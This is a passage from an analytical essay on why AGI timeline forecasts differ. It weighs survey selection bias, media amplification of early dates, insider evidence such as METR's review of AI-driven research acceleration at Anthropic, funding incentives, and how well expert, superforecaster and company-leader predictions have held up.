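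Finally, people invited to a survey decide whether to answer. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey and got 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If 20% of the invited researchers had short timelines and were twice as likely as the rest to reply, they would make up 33% of respondents. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues checked for this sort of bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but they couldn't compare respondents' timelines with those of people who didn't reply. Someone involved in the surveys has said that the invitations weren't very specific about the topic, which should have made it harder for people to choose whether to reply based on their opinion of it. Offering people $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

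*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also warns that expert surveys may contain too many optimists, but it cites AI Impacts for this, so its warning isn't independent evidence. Selection may also have made the surveys' forecast dates too late, because the surveys probably contain too few people from the leading laboratories.

### Experts who chose their subject

We could try to avoid selection by asking people with no special interest in AI, but they would know less about it. This trade-off appears throughout *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Benjamin Todd's March 2025 review for 80,000 Hours of what five groups of experts expect. The last three groups in the table used the same Metaculus definition of AGI.

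| Group and date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | Selection | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies, January 2025 | 2026 | Strong, and they gain from hype | See the next generation of AI first |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | Weaker | Understand the technology, but aren't trained forecasters |
| Metaculus users, January 2025 | 2027 | Seem unusually interested in AI | Good at near-term forecasts |
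| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Not chosen for an interest in AI | Know less about AI |
| Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, 2023 | About 2029 | More inclined to think AI important | Know more about AI than most superforecasters |

The last two rows compare two groups of excellent forecasters who used the same definition but gave dates 18 years apart. News must account for part of the gap, because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, while Samotsvety answered afterwards and gave much earlier dates than it had in 2022. The rest could reflect selection or greater knowledge, since people who think AI is important also spend more time learning about it.

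80,000 Hours gives some weight to every group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility. Spreading the weight is a sensible precaution against one group's peculiarities, but it doesn't remove a bias that several groups share. Company heads, Metaculus users and Samotsvety may all tend to predict early dates because of who they are.

### Early dates travel further

Outsiders seldom poll a community, so they hear only the forecasts that other people repeat. A forecast that AGI is three years away makes a better story than one that puts it in the 2060s. In a community where 60 members forecast early arrival and 40 forecast late arrival, the ratio of early to late forecasts is 1.5. If people repeat each early forecast three times as often as each late one, the ratio among repeated forecasts is 4.5. About 82% of the forecasts an outsider hears are then early, and she might not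 guess that two in five members disagree.

*AI 2027* probably gave many people the impression that AI safety researchers typically expect AGI between 2027 and 2029. One forum user pointed out that it and *Situational Awareness*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, each had its own website and reached more ordinary readers than other forecasts did. Anyone who knew only these two could easily get that impression.

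When the scenario AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast was already later than 2027, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland has explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing the date would have meant a lot of work on a nearly finished draft. A footnote on the front page gave their later medians, but far more people will have seen the title. Scott Alexander, who also worked on the scenario, set out his own later dates on Astral Codex Ten after a dispute with someone who had misinterpreted his views.

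A single date also doesn't show how unsure each person is. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he saw only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. For superintelligence, the range was 2027 to 2195.

Another forum user argued that early dates deserve the extra attention because governments have to act now if AGI is coming soon. Someone replied that early forecasts spread because they are surprising, not because governments need to act, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the surprise exaggerated them by just the amount that good strategy required. This person recommended first correcting for the exaggeration and then deciding how much extra attention short timelines deserve. This seems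 right, and the first user agreed that longer timelines needed more coverage.

### Planning for what may not happen

What people work on can be as misleading as what they publish. Toby Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. A researcher who agrees with him may also think that her work would matter six times as much if it did arrive that soon. Short timelines then account for

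(0.2 × 6) / (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1) = 60%

of the expected value of her work. It could be sensible for her to devote her career to a possibility that she thinks is 80% likely not to come about. Colleagues who know her projects but not her probabilities would probably assume that she expects AGI within five years.

In the discussion of Ord's argument for broad timelines, one commenter argues that work aimed at short timelines might matter more because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, early AGI is more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. This commenter also gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, so the timelines they would plan for are close to the ones they forecast.

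Ord starts from his 20% estimate and reaches a different conclusion. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real impact, so the risk that transformative AI arrives first reduces its expected value by only a fifth. Slow projects can also grow enormously. Giving What We Can has grown to more than 10,000 members since he co-founded it in 2009 to encourage people to give to charity. He worries that people who work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early AI and started betting on it, though he isn't sure. Another commenter thinks they don't hedge enough, and has seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AGI came soon.

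These two informed observers disagree about which timelines the field's work is based on, so its projects are a poor guide to what its members believe. A survey could measure the difference between members' beliefs and their plans by asking each member for her median forecast year and the year she plans around.

### Before and after joining

To separate selection from influence, we need the same people's forecasts from before and after they join a community or move, and forecasts over the same period from similar people who did neither. Here is what the results might look like, with invented numbers:

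| Group | Average date at the start | Average date a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Joined a Bay Area laboratory | 2032 | 2030 |
| Applied and narrowly missed getting a job | 2032 | 2031 |
| Other AI researchers | 2045 | 2044 |

After a year, the new staff expect AGI 14 years earlier than other researchers do. Selection accounts for 13 of those years, because the gap was already that large before anyone joined. Over the year, the new staff moved their forecasts two years earlier, but unsuccessful applicants moved theirs one year earlier without joining, so joining explains only one year of the new staff's shift.

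The comparison groups are essential because outsiders change their minds too. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 39% of US adults in August 2026 expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 44% did in a September survey. A new Anthropic employee who became more confident of this that month might have done so without joining the company.

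A fellowship with too many good applicants could choose among its finalists by lottery, so that those accepted and those rejected would initially differ only by chance. It should collect forecasts before people apply, since applicants may say what they think the selectors want to hear, and it should keep surveying those who leave. Even then, an effect of joining a laboratory could come from colleagues or from unreleased models. It could help to compare office staff with remote staff, who see the models but miss most of the conversations, and with people who move to San Francisco for other work, who hear many of the same conversations without seeing the models.

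None of the surveys and experiments described so far did this for AI timelines, although a laboratory may have unpublished data. The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, but its figures suggest how strong selection can be. The audience's average estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 50.5% before the talk and 56.9% after it, while AI researchers had averaged 16.2% in 2023. The gap between the audience and the researchers was therefore about 34 percentage points before the talk and 41 after it. Some of the initial gap comes from the different wording and the years between the surveys, but the choice to attend probably mattered more than what people heard there.

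The Anthropic survey by Sacher and colleagues allows a rough comparison between the company's staff and similar workers, but only at one point in time. On average, staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expect 28%. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* gives 33% for US workers in computing, engineering and science, and 40% for the regular AI users among them. Comparing staff with these regular users reduces the gap from 47 points to 35. The remaining 35 could come from whom Anthropic hires, what its staff see, what they tell one another, or how easy their jobs are to automate. Regular users are also self-selected, because people who expect a lot from AI have more reason to use it.

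The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys its LEAP panel every month, and could ask members to report when they change employer or city. A study of these moves would probably need many more movers than the panel can supply. If the changes in people's forecasts over a year have a standard deviation of five years, the study needs about 400 people who joined a community and 400 who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting that joining shifts forecasts by one year.

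## Inside evidence, incentives and the forecasting record

The best defence of people with short timelines is that they agree because they see the same evidence, not because they live in a bubble. Two doctors who look at the same clear X-ray will probably agree on the diagnosis for the same reason. Staff at AI laboratories use new models months before the public does, see the results of training runs, and know how much AI speeds up their own research. If this evidence points to AGI soon, they should agree with one another and disagree with outsiders, even if they have never discussed the subject. If the defence is right, outsiders who see the evidence will move to earlier dates, and insiders will have the better forecasting record.

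### Evidence from inside a laboratory

In 2026 Anthropic gave researchers from METR an unusually good look at its private evidence. They spent 11 weeks on the company's data about training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

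Much of this evidence came from models that the public couldn't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, so in this case insiders did know something outsiders didn't.

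The estimate is very uncertain. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further caveats that the benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

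According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so seeing the private evidence moved some well-informed people in the direction the defence predicts. Their earlier expectation also suggests that they hadn't simply been deferring to the laboratories, which had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. But METR is in Berkeley, and its staff belong to the communities whose judgement is in question. A stronger test would be to show the same material to a few superforecasters, or to a well-informed sceptic such as Ege Erdil, and compare their forecast dates before and after.

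Outsiders have to rely on METR's verdict because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Infobae, METR admitted that the public must trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

Evidence from unreleased models also stops being private when a company releases them. It can justify insiders changing their forecasts some months before everyone else, but it can't easily explain a gap that lasts for years. By the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts could use far better models than any laboratory had in 2023, yet they gave a much later date for AGI than LessWrong readers had given in 2023. Most of the difference must come from how people interpret AI systems or from how the questions were worded, rather than from who saw the systems first.

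### A measurement that everyone can see

METR's best-known evidence, its graph of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, is public. A model with a three-hour time horizon at 80% reliability succeeds at about 80% of tasks that take a person three hours. Outsiders can examine the method, as they can't with a secret training run, and argue about whether the tasks resemble real work. The AI Futures Project says the trend in these horizons is flawed but considers it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding.

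To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to assume how quickly the horizon doubles and how long it must become. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. AI had reached a three-hour horizon by April 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. If we count a year as 2,000 working hours and assume steady doubling, Kokotajlo's newer figures give

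log₂(2,000 / 3) × 4 months ≈ 38 months

which leads to the middle of 2029. His older figures give

log₂(6,000 / 3) × 5.5 months ≈ 60 months

which leads to the spring of 2031. His full model is more complicated, but even in this simple version the same measurement gives dates two years apart. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, are open about a worse problem: it isn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling should come faster than the last. Two forecasters could accept every point on METR's graph and still expect AGI in different decades.

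### Money and secrecy

In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor gave a less flattering explanation of early AGI dates. She argued that people who predict AGI will arrive soon attract more funding, and that nobody can examine their reasons when they keep them secret. One justification for the secrecy was that sharing the reasons would help others build AGI sooner, but Taylor called the whole arrangement a scam.

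Seven years later, Anthropic gave a similar justification for its redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish may well be right about the danger, but a company with poor evidence could say the same, so outsiders can't infer from his explanation that the evidence is good. They have more information than Taylor did, because METR saw the evidence and was free to reach its own conclusions.

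Scott Alexander objected in the comments on Taylor's essay that she had counted only the pressures towards early dates. He compared her argument to an essay that lists people's biases towards supporting the Democratic Party, never mentions that Republicans might have similar ones, and concludes that the Democrats are a scam. He thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about biases towards late dates, so hers shouldn't change readers' minds. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

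Taylor agreed that such a survey might be useful, but she didn't think she could have written the opposite essay honestly. She replied that courts hear the case for one side even though somebody could always argue for the other, and that some cases turn out to be stronger. She also said she couldn't rule out equally strong pressures towards late dates.

Alexander is right that we need to know the net effect of these pressures. Suppose a laboratory head says AGI will arrive in 2032. A critic who thinks the wish to please investors moved this date four years earlier will correct it to 2036. But if fear of ridicule also moved it three years later, the right correction is only to 2033. Taylor's list of pressures is still worth having, because nobody can estimate the net effect without knowing what the pressures are, but the list alone isn't enough to work out the size or even the direction of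 that effect.

Funding can also favour early dates without anyone lying. Suppose ten founders honestly estimate when AGI will arrive, their estimates are scattered around 2040 with a standard deviation of five years, and an investor backs the founder with the earliest date. The earliest of ten such estimates is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the founder who gets the money will expect AGI in about 2032. He can profit from that forecast and still sincerely believe it, so proof of his sincerity wouldn't answer Taylor's complaint about funding.

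A company's incentives may conflict. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR visited, and might have gained from looking fast. Yet Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a case in which Anthropic's public statement was more modest than its private one. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. A company can also have a reason to look slow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold for these risks.

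A forecaster's incentive is therefore a reason to give the forecast less weight and look for evidence from people without that incentive, but not a reason to think the forecast is wrong. If money and hype were the main influence on people with short timelines, their past forecasts should mostly have overestimated how fast AI would progress, which we can check.

### Most forecasters were too slow

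The 2022 persuasion tournament, in which superforecasters and experts argued for months about threats to humanity, included questions about AI whose answers are now known. Three were about how well AI would do on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that superforecasters and experts assigned to the actual outcomes, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and adds the ratio between the two groups' probabilities.

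| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups thought all four results were unlikely, but the experts were less surprised. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the same general improvement in language models produced all four. If we treat them as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. The right figure is probably between these two, and much closer to 3.

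The climate questions give another reason for caution. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove about twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. The climate experts were not the same people as the AI experts, but both groups expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Both groups could have expected more progress because optimists are more likely to enter their fields.

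The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions that had come due, and that neither did better than a simple rule extending the current trend when forecasters were scored individually. The tournament's AI results are therefore modest evidence that people who know the field predicted its progress better. They provide little information about secret evidence, because AI experts don't necessarily work at leading laboratories.

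LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, made the same kind of error. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still years too slow, but with so few problems, a few lucky answers could change a model's score a lot.

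Todd found similar errors on other questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

The largest apparent miss was a forecast about unsolved mathematics that underestimated AI. A bubble that only exaggerated AI progress would not have produced it. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not formally validated the result. Eric Schmidt was among the few who had predicted it, and Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

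Company leaders made the opposite error. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. But 18 months is three times as long as six, and tripling a longer forecast is not a small correction. It would move the upper end of Demis Hassabis's forecast of three to five years for a system with all human cognitive abilities to 15 years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tally, records misses for Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk on claims about 2025, and counts only one success among five settled forecasts. The tally is limited by design to the loudest predictions, so we can't use it to estimate how often insiders are wrong.

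### Scoring people with short timelines

An AI Digest survey comes closer to testing the communities themselves. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would progress that year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table shows some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025, reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

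| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 is the human expert score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
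| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On technology, these forecasters were about right or too slow more often than too fast. An outdated starting figure in the survey may explain part of the revenue error, but Epoch AI calculates that the forecast would still have been well below $30 billion with the correct figure. In the last row, the forecasters greatly overestimated how much other people would worry about their subject, which is the kind of mistake a bubble should produce.

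In the survey, people who expected AGI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so the survey doesn't show that expecting AGI sooner goes with better judgement. Those with later dates were very slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance.

*AI 2027* provides a more detailed record, because its scenario includes dated predictions for benchmarks, revenue and computing power. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change that takes 13 months in the scenario takes 20 in reality. For example, the top score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025 in the scenario, but the best real score at that time was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster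 than in the scenario.

They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of this increase may come from the August version leaving out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had been too fast. The result also depends on the method of averaging. In February the mean was already 75% over individual predictions, but roughly 65% over categories. They were grading their own work, though they published the predictions and results so others could check them.

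In November the error seemed to change direction, at least on one measure. If METR's findings about Anthropic are right, AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say this is five months ahead of the scenario. Under even the most aggressive of their own model forecasts from three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by then was less than 4%. Either a group well known for early dates had badly underestimated the pace, or METR's uncertain estimate is too high.

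The group now expects that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, there will be AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. Other prominent forecasters also revised their views after it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks they moved in the right direction but worries that some are overreacting. Because so much of their new agreement rests on METR's report, the agreement should count for little more than the report itself, at least until someone can check the redacted evidence.

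### From benchmarks to AGI dates

Someone can forecast benchmark scores perfectly and still be decades wrong about AGI. Epoch AI points out that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about what those scores mean. Erdil considers high scores weaker evidence that AGI is close than Lifland does, so a correct forecast of next year's scores can't settle the question. RE-Bench problems, for example, have clear goals and quick feedback, while research at a company can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. An AI could beat experts on RE-Bench for years before it could take over company research.

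In 2020, Ajeya Cotra correctly predicted that growing computing power would drive rapid progress in AI, but her central date for AGI was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that this date no longer seems plausible and may be about 20 years too late. Nobody can confirm that before AGI arrives. If it is right, an influential insider understood what would drive the technology and still gave a date that was much too late, whereas critics complain that insiders' dates are too early.

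The record is also little help in deciding who to believe on long-range questions in general. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

A good forecasting record would still weaken the charge that people with short timelines are in a bubble. If they had lost touch with the evidence, they should have kept overestimating progress, and on most of the technical questions above they didn't. But they could be well informed about benchmarks and still hear only one side of the argument about what has to happen between a high score and AGI. They could also distrust anyone who raises the other side. Neither problem would make their benchmark forecasts worse, so good benchmark forecasts can't rule out either one.

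Questions closer to AGI will take longer to resolve. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence. A laboratory engineer who gave the event a 50% chance would risk more, because a "no" would favour the superforecasters over her by about 2 to 1.
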